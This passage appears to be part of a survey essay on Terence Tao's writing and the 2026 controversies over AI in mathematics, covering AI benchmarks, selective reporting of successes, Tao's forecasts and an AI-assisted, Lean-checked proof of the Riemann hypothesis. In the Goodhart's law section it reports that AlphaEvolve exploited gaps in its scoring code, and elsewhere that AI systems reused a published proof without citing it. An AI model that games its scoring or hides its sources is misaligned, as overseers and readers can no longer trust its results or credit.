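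Finally, Tao keeps only the pairs for which the coefficient of s²t in the product, ad + bc, is 1. These pairs form a three-dimensional surface inside a five-dimensional space. A polynomial change of variables turns this complicated-looking surface into ordinary three-dimensional complex space, and the multiplication becomes the map above. Tao calls this a miracle and says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

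The three points with the same image correspond to the three choices of L, up to sign, among the factors of the cubic s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2).

At the end of the post, Tao discloses that he used a chatbot to discuss aspects of the problem and confirm several calculations. The mathematician Max Weinreich objects to this in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), an essay that argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics. He writes that Tao meant the post to show what mathematicians can still contribute, but that it is itself a report of AI-generated thoughts. He compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. In his analogy, the novice may win a game but only relays the grandmasters' moves.

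Weinreich's description goes further than the disclosure, which mentions discussion and checking. Tao also made choices that a messenger would not need to make, such as replacing the usual algebra with estimates from analysis, his own field. Weinreich argues that people come to understand a proof by writing it up, and Tao describes the post as an exercise for himself. But the disclosure does not identify which ideas came from the chatbot, so readers cannot tell how much of the explanation is Tao's.

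### The missing failures

A single case can prove that something is possible. The three points refute the Jacobian conjecture regardless of how many attempts failed before somebody found them. But such cases don't show how often AI succeeds, because people seldom report failures. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". His essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), based on his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, lists other things that announcements often leave out: the number of attempts, the computing power, the human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

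If a system has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. If its makers publish only the successful try and not the number of attempts, the system looks far more reliable than it is.

Tao made a similar argument on Mastodon in July 2025, after several AI models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Contestants work alone, with pen and paper, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Tao imagined giving them several days, textbooks and software, and letting them work as a team with hints from their leader. The leader would submit only the best attempt, or nothing if none was good. Students who would not have won a bronze medal under the normal rules might then win gold. He therefore warned against comparing scores unless the tests were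 held under the same conditions, fixed in advance.

The Erdős problems raise the same difficulty. According to the Rényi Institute (2026), AI systems had solved several of the easier ones by February 2026, and Tao called the Erdős problems website a "hotbed" of activity. He keeps a wiki page of AI contributions to the problems. It separates solutions with no known precedent from those where an earlier solution has been found, and has other categories for literature searches, formalisations and work done jointly with people. Entries can move between categories, as an LLM's proof for problem 281 did when somebody found an older solution.

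Tao warns that the page is not a benchmark. The problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and some have stayed open only because few people tried them. In a Mastodon post of January 2026, Tao discussed problem 728, for which nobody had found an earlier solution. Erdős had stated it incorrectly, and the corrected version was only a few months old, which helps explain why the literature had no answer. By August the website had dozens of AI-generated proofs. In many cases no expert had yet vouched for them, and some submitters said they were not qualified to do so.

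In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, report a controlled test they designed using Tao's list of shortcomings. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems tried all 68 without human help, on a budget of $300 per problem, and had to give their answers in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. This is a real success rate, but only for these hard problems at this budget. A larger budget or an easier selection could give a very different figure.

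### First Proof

First Proof is a project run by the mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams. It tests AI on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so the answers cannot be in the training data. The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. Anyone could try the ten problems for a week, and nobody enforced rules or graded the answers. OpenAI initially thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right but later concluded that it was wrong. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), the company estimates at least five of its other attempts were probably correct.

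*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers ran all the tests for the second batch themselves. They collected ten problems with proofs of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried the problems on several public models, none of which solved any. Four systems then had 24 hours and a single attempt at each problem. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were "harnesses", programs that call an existing model many times to plan, write and check a proof. Thirty experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

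Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. One system solved a problem about random processes by a new method that impressed the referees, but none made real progress on one problem in geometry. The systems often explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest steps only briefly. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them reused even the labels in his paper without citing it. The referees were instructed to pass correct mathematics however bad the citations were, so a journal would not necessarily have accepted a solution that passed.

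ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, while the most expensive harness, from UCLA, cost $4,799. Tao was one of that harness's principal investigators. In his August essay, he put the cost of the test at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

The preliminary trials removed questions that public models could answer easily, which made the test harder than a random sample of such questions would have been. But the test was easier than research on open problems in one respect, because every problem had a known, fairly short proof and an open problem may have none. The test also leaves out finding good questions and definitions, which the organisers consider at least as important as proving things.

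Anthropic and OpenAI gave the project unrestricted donations. Weinreich calls it absurd for AI companies to fund a neutral evaluation of their own products, and points out that some of the money went to the referees as research funding. The organisers say none of it paid the editors or directors. The referees did not know which system they were grading, so they could not easily have favoured a particular donor. Anonymous grading cannot remove a general bias towards AI, but the organisers published the solutions, referee reports and logs, so other mathematicians can check the verdicts.

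The third batch, released on 14 October 2026, had ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored each solution for correctness between −1 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Because scores could be negative, a system without a good proof could do better by submitting nothing. The models below come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

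| System | Models used | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and four others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege submitted only five solutions, three of which were correct. MerLean passed fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, which shows that a harness does not always help. Kimi K3 was the only open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), and all its solutions had major errors.

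ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, and at a lower cost ($1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra), according to First Proof (2026). Some of the difference may come from changes in the test. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

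Between them, the systems solved all ten problems, but their writing was weaker than their mathematics. Referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. The organisers plan a fourth batch for January 2027, with separate tests to find out how open-weight models fail.

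## Tao's forecasts and the 2026 dispute over the aims of mathematics

### What Tao expected

Tao has made predictions about future AI systems, mostly outside the blog. In 2023, after watching GPT-4 fail on real problems, he predicted that by 2026 AI would be a "trustworthy co-author" for research mathematicians "when used properly". *The 2026 prediction* (2026) starts from this forecast. In September 2024, he tried OpenAI's o1 model on difficult problems and said that using it was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student".

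By March 2026 Tao thought the current AI models were "ready for primetime". But in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that year, according to the news site Hvylya, he said he expected teams of humans and AI to dominate mathematics "for a lot longer". He expected this because AI was still terrible at some things and he thought some ingredients were missing.

Tao's boldest forecast was about the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao said on a podcast in October 2026 that AI still could not make any progress on it. He thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

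Companies and journalists used these remarks differently. In March 2026, Chris Nicholson published an article on OpenAI's forum with "ready for primetime" in the headline. It presented the 2024 and 2026 remarks as stages in Tao's "journey", so a company that sells the models was using his change of mind as an endorsement. Hvylya took almost the opposite message from the podcast, that fully autonomous AI mathematicians "remain far off".

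In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) credits Tao with foreseeing how AI would change mathematics as a human activity, citing Tao's statement in an October interview that the subject was entering an "industrial era". Zador uses the October podcast remark to show how unexpected the Riemann proof was. These examples are good evidence that people quote Tao, but they don't show that a laboratory changed its plans because of him.

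### The results of autumn 2026

On 7 September 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result the next day. The Navier–Stokes equations include friction, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow that obeys them always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof shows that it need not, because a suitable outside force can make the fluid's speed become infinite in a finite time. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) recalls describing the moment as "Deep Blue–Kasparov", after the computer and the world chess champion it beat in 1997.

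OpenAI's mass release followed on 6 October. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) counts 372 results in 719 files. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) says that Quanta Magazine counted 377 and reported that most came from a single prompt. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, wrote that OpenAI had claimed every major open problem he had mentioned in public.

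The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, was resolved six weeks later. Near a large number t, roughly one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln t for every whole number t from 2 to a million predicts about 78,627 primes. There are 78,498, so the prediction is about 129 too high. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every x, the error in the predicted number of primes up to x is at most a fixed multiple of √x · ln x. A generalised version gives a similar bound for primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

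On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved both versions. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed on 21 November that the code had passed their checks.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checking program found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version rewritten with Claude, which also passed. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original.

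Tao's own post on the subject is short. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists three results announced that day, starting with the one that mathematicians had digested best:

- Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy use of AI, proved that a fluid obeying the Euler equations can reach a singularity with no outside force. They wrote a readable proof and formalised it in Lean.
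- Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which is stronger than OpenAI's result. Tao could see the general strategy: compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. He thought the paper still needed a proper, professional write-up.
- The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean. Tao expected its digestion to take some time, but noted that there was at least a human author to ask.

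### How the forecasts fared

Tao's October remark about the Riemann hypothesis was much too cautious. He expected further progress in about 24 years, but a complete proof arrived five weeks later. Most forecasters were wrong too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the date forecast on the site Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July, and was 2035 just before the announcement.

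A remark Tao made earlier, in March, has held up better. He said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. But it may contain a new connection. Alpöge started from Stepanov's proof of a simpler analogue of the hypothesis and combined it with "theta lifts", a tool from a different part of number theory. Zador also mapped the Lean files onto 35 fields of mathematics and found steps in 12 of them, more than for any of the four other proofs he examined. The map is rough because it relies on the names of files and results. It measures how many fields a proof uses but doesn't show whether any particular link is new.

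The 2023 forecast is harder to score. It was too modest in one respect, because Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and people don't usually expect that of a co-author. Whether it was otherwise accurate depends on the meaning of "trustworthy". Tao was right almost to the year if it means that people can rely on the mathematics once Lean has checked it, and "when used properly" arguably covers the checking. But the systems of 2026 fell short if it means what people expect of a human colleague, who cites earlier work and explains the difficult steps. OpenAI had to retract papers, and First Proof's referees often found the citations inadequate.

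It is too early to judge Tao's forecast about hybrid teams. The Riemann proof fits it, since an expert and a model worked on the proof together for months, but the October results came mostly from single prompts. Tao's comparison to a mediocre graduate student described one model in 2024, and later progress does not make it wrong.

### One result, five stages

In his Congress essay of August 2026, Tao asks what mathematicians should value if AI soon does a reasonable share of research-level mathematics at a reasonable cost. He deliberately treats this as an assumption rather than a forecast, and he does not ask readers to believe it or want it. The events of the autumn have made the assumption much easier to accept.

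He writes that mathematicians want several things, including solved problems, new theories, trained students and results of lasting beauty. For most of history these went together, because someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique that others then learned and used elsewhere. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair guide to progress on the other goals.

Goodhart's law describes how such guides fail: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart first made the observation about monetary policy, and Tao takes this wording from Marilyn Strathern. Suppose a mathematics department promotes people by how many open problems they solve. This works fairly well while they have to find the proofs themselves, because they learn something in the process. Once a machine can supply the proofs, the count can rise without anyone learning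 anything.

Tao gives two reasons to expect this from AI in particular. First, generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what people meant to measure. AlphaEvolve found such gaps in its scoring code. Second, AI companies gain financially from achievements they can quote.

Tao then tries to define what mathematicians want from problem solving, adding to the definition each time he finds a gap. "Solve as many problems as possible" would reward wrong proofs, so he adds verification. A verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so he adds exposition. A well-written proof contributes little if other mathematicians never absorb it into their work, so he adds acceptance. The last stage is canonicalisation, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and enters the textbooks. Tao considers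 this the slowest and most valuable stage. It also produced the theories on which AI systems were trained.

Tao thinks the exposition of a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. His example is a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by working through such papers, but he was an exceptionally strong reader, and others may have given up.

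If AI speeds up the first stages and not the later ones, results will pile up between them. Tao calls this proof abundance and points out that journals, prizes and hiring are all based on the assumption that proofs are scarce. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digestion. In a guest post, *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) similarly proposes that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of academic credit that has gone to proofs of open problems.

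Tao also suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit to others. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it.

### The rule and the Riemann proof

Three months later the Riemann proof put this rule to the test.

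| Stage | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Generation | Complete since 16 November, according to Alpöge's timeline |
| Verification | Complete, with several independent checks |
| Exposition | Only drafts and partial guides |
| Acceptance | The theorem is established, but experts are still studying the argument |
| Canonicalisation | Still to come |

According to Torres, Alpöge said that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it derives the hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses that it does not prove. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes Thorne's talk about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge on 1 December. Under Tao's rule, however,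 the authors should give the talk themselves, and a lecture about a proof need not explain all of it.

The proof is incomplete by this rule, but the theorem is still true and mathematicians can already use it. Yates mentions hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Mathematicians can now drop that condition without understanding any of Alpöge's code. Ranking proofs only by how well people can explain them leaves out this benefit.

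The ban on publishing would also have kept Alpöge's code private until he could give a good talk, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked it or started writing guides to it before then. The rule makes more sense for deciding when the work is finished and when a journal should accept it than for deciding when to release it. Consistent with this, Tao announced the proof on his blog the same day and pointed readers to the discussion where people were trying to extract its strategy.

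Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to calling such a result a proof in the full sense. In their September guest post, they distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and use. The two used to come together because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first grasping its main ideas. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they extend the criticism to the new result.

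Their distinction is useful, but "empty" goes too far. They concede in the earlier post that a Lean proof provides certainty, and intelligible arguments have often lacked it. They mention William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces. Other mathematicians once criticised its incomplete proofs as a "roadblock".

### What the medallists meant by misalignment

Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration on 11 September saying that the goals of AI companies and those of the mathematical community are "severely misaligned".

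The medallists use "misalignment" mainly to describe people and institutions, whereas in AI safety it usually means that an AI system pursues something its makers or users did not intend. The companies want to solve famous problems to show how good their models are, while mathematicians want to understand why things are true and have used famous problems as landmarks. A model could do exactly what its company asked and still cause the harm the medallists describe.

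The medallists later use the word more broadly, for a gap between what people get from AI and what they wanted the work to achieve. Years of training used to produce both an answer and a person able to ask the next question. If AI supplies only the answer, the work no longer produces that person. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and the medallists expect other scientific and creative professions to face the same problem.

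The medallists complain that companies announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new ideas or cited the earlier work. They also worry about students, who often learn by working on problems that an adviser chose for them.

They write that AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study, and they do not oppose AI itself. But they make no specific requests of the companies, such as a delay before publication or a minimum standard of citation. Tao says that the declaration grew out of a week of discussion and regrets that there was no time for wider consultation. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, makes 23 recommendations and is a better guide to what people should do.

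### What mathematicians should do about it

The guest authors on Tao's blog mostly agree that understanding matters more than answers. They disagree about who has to change.

Sophie Huiberts argues that whoever releases a proof is responsible for explaining to the field which steps are new and which are well known. OpenAI did not do this, and by publishing first it took the opportunity away from people who would have. Some of its customers had already found results with ChatGPT and were writing them up. She denies that 6 October was a turning point, because experts would soon have found similar results with or without AI. That claim is hard to test, but her point about customers does not depend on it.

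Cohn (2026) explains in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the leftover work is so unwelcome because going through a messy AI proof can take a long time and earns less credit than the discovery. Cohn had worked for years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving, and he considers her solution a gain for everyone, including himself, because it opened up new work that he could join. A correct but impenetrable proof does much less for the others who tried to solve the problem. Cohn compares such a proof to Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, which other mathematicians have never fully understood. The comparison is imperfect because Lean has verified the Riemann proof, so mathematicians can at least rely on its conclusion.

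Frank Calegari agrees that OpenAI's papers are "atrociously written". But Calegari (2026) argues in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that mathematicians have little power over trillion-dollar companies and a great deal over whom they hire, what they publish and how they train students. As a warning, he cites the classification of finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced its completion in 1983, somewhat prematurely, and many mathematicians then lost interest in the subject although rich questions remained. Calegari wants departments to reward people who return to such subjects, find better proofs and ask what comes next.

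This is the most practical proposal and is close to Tao's own. In his October lecture, Tao described a future "Math 2.0" in which AI tools help sustain the mathematical community as well as solve its open problems. The proposal would be hard to carry out because departments would have to change what they reward while the companies continue to make headlines by solving problems.

Jeremy Avigad is more optimistic in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), where he advises his colleagues to solve harder problems and "think bigger thoughts". He expects human judgement to remain important because the most valuable ideas can take decades to prove useful. Bernhard Riemann's lecture on the foundations of geometry, for example, was published in 1868 and later became essential to Einstein's theory of gravity. No training method that rewards a model for correct answers could have measured the lecture's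 value at the time.

Avigad also wrote, in early October, that AI had solved open problems by "cobbling together available techniques". The Riemann proof may fit that description, since Tao's first impression was that it draws on the full power of modern number theory. If so, existing techniques go much further than most people had supposed, and "harder problems" are less likely to be out of AI's reach. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, doubts that the description was ever adequate. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) writes that the AI systems he has used are "already producing beautiful new ideas", and he expects all mathematicians to learn how it feels to be unable to keep up.

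Max Weinreich, who criticised Tao's use of a chatbot in the Jacobian post, rejects AI in mathematics altogether. The best argument for his position starts from the premise, which Cohn shares, that people understand mathematics only by working through it themselves. If so, mathematicians miss a chance to learn whenever they hand a task to a machine, whether or not they disclose using AI. These tasks include the writing and explaining that Tao hopes to encourage.

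Refusing to use AI could protect a student's education, and Tao wants tight restrictions on AI in the training of students. Refusal is harder in research, because Claude helped to write the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a number theorist who refuses AI must now either ignore that proof or study it.
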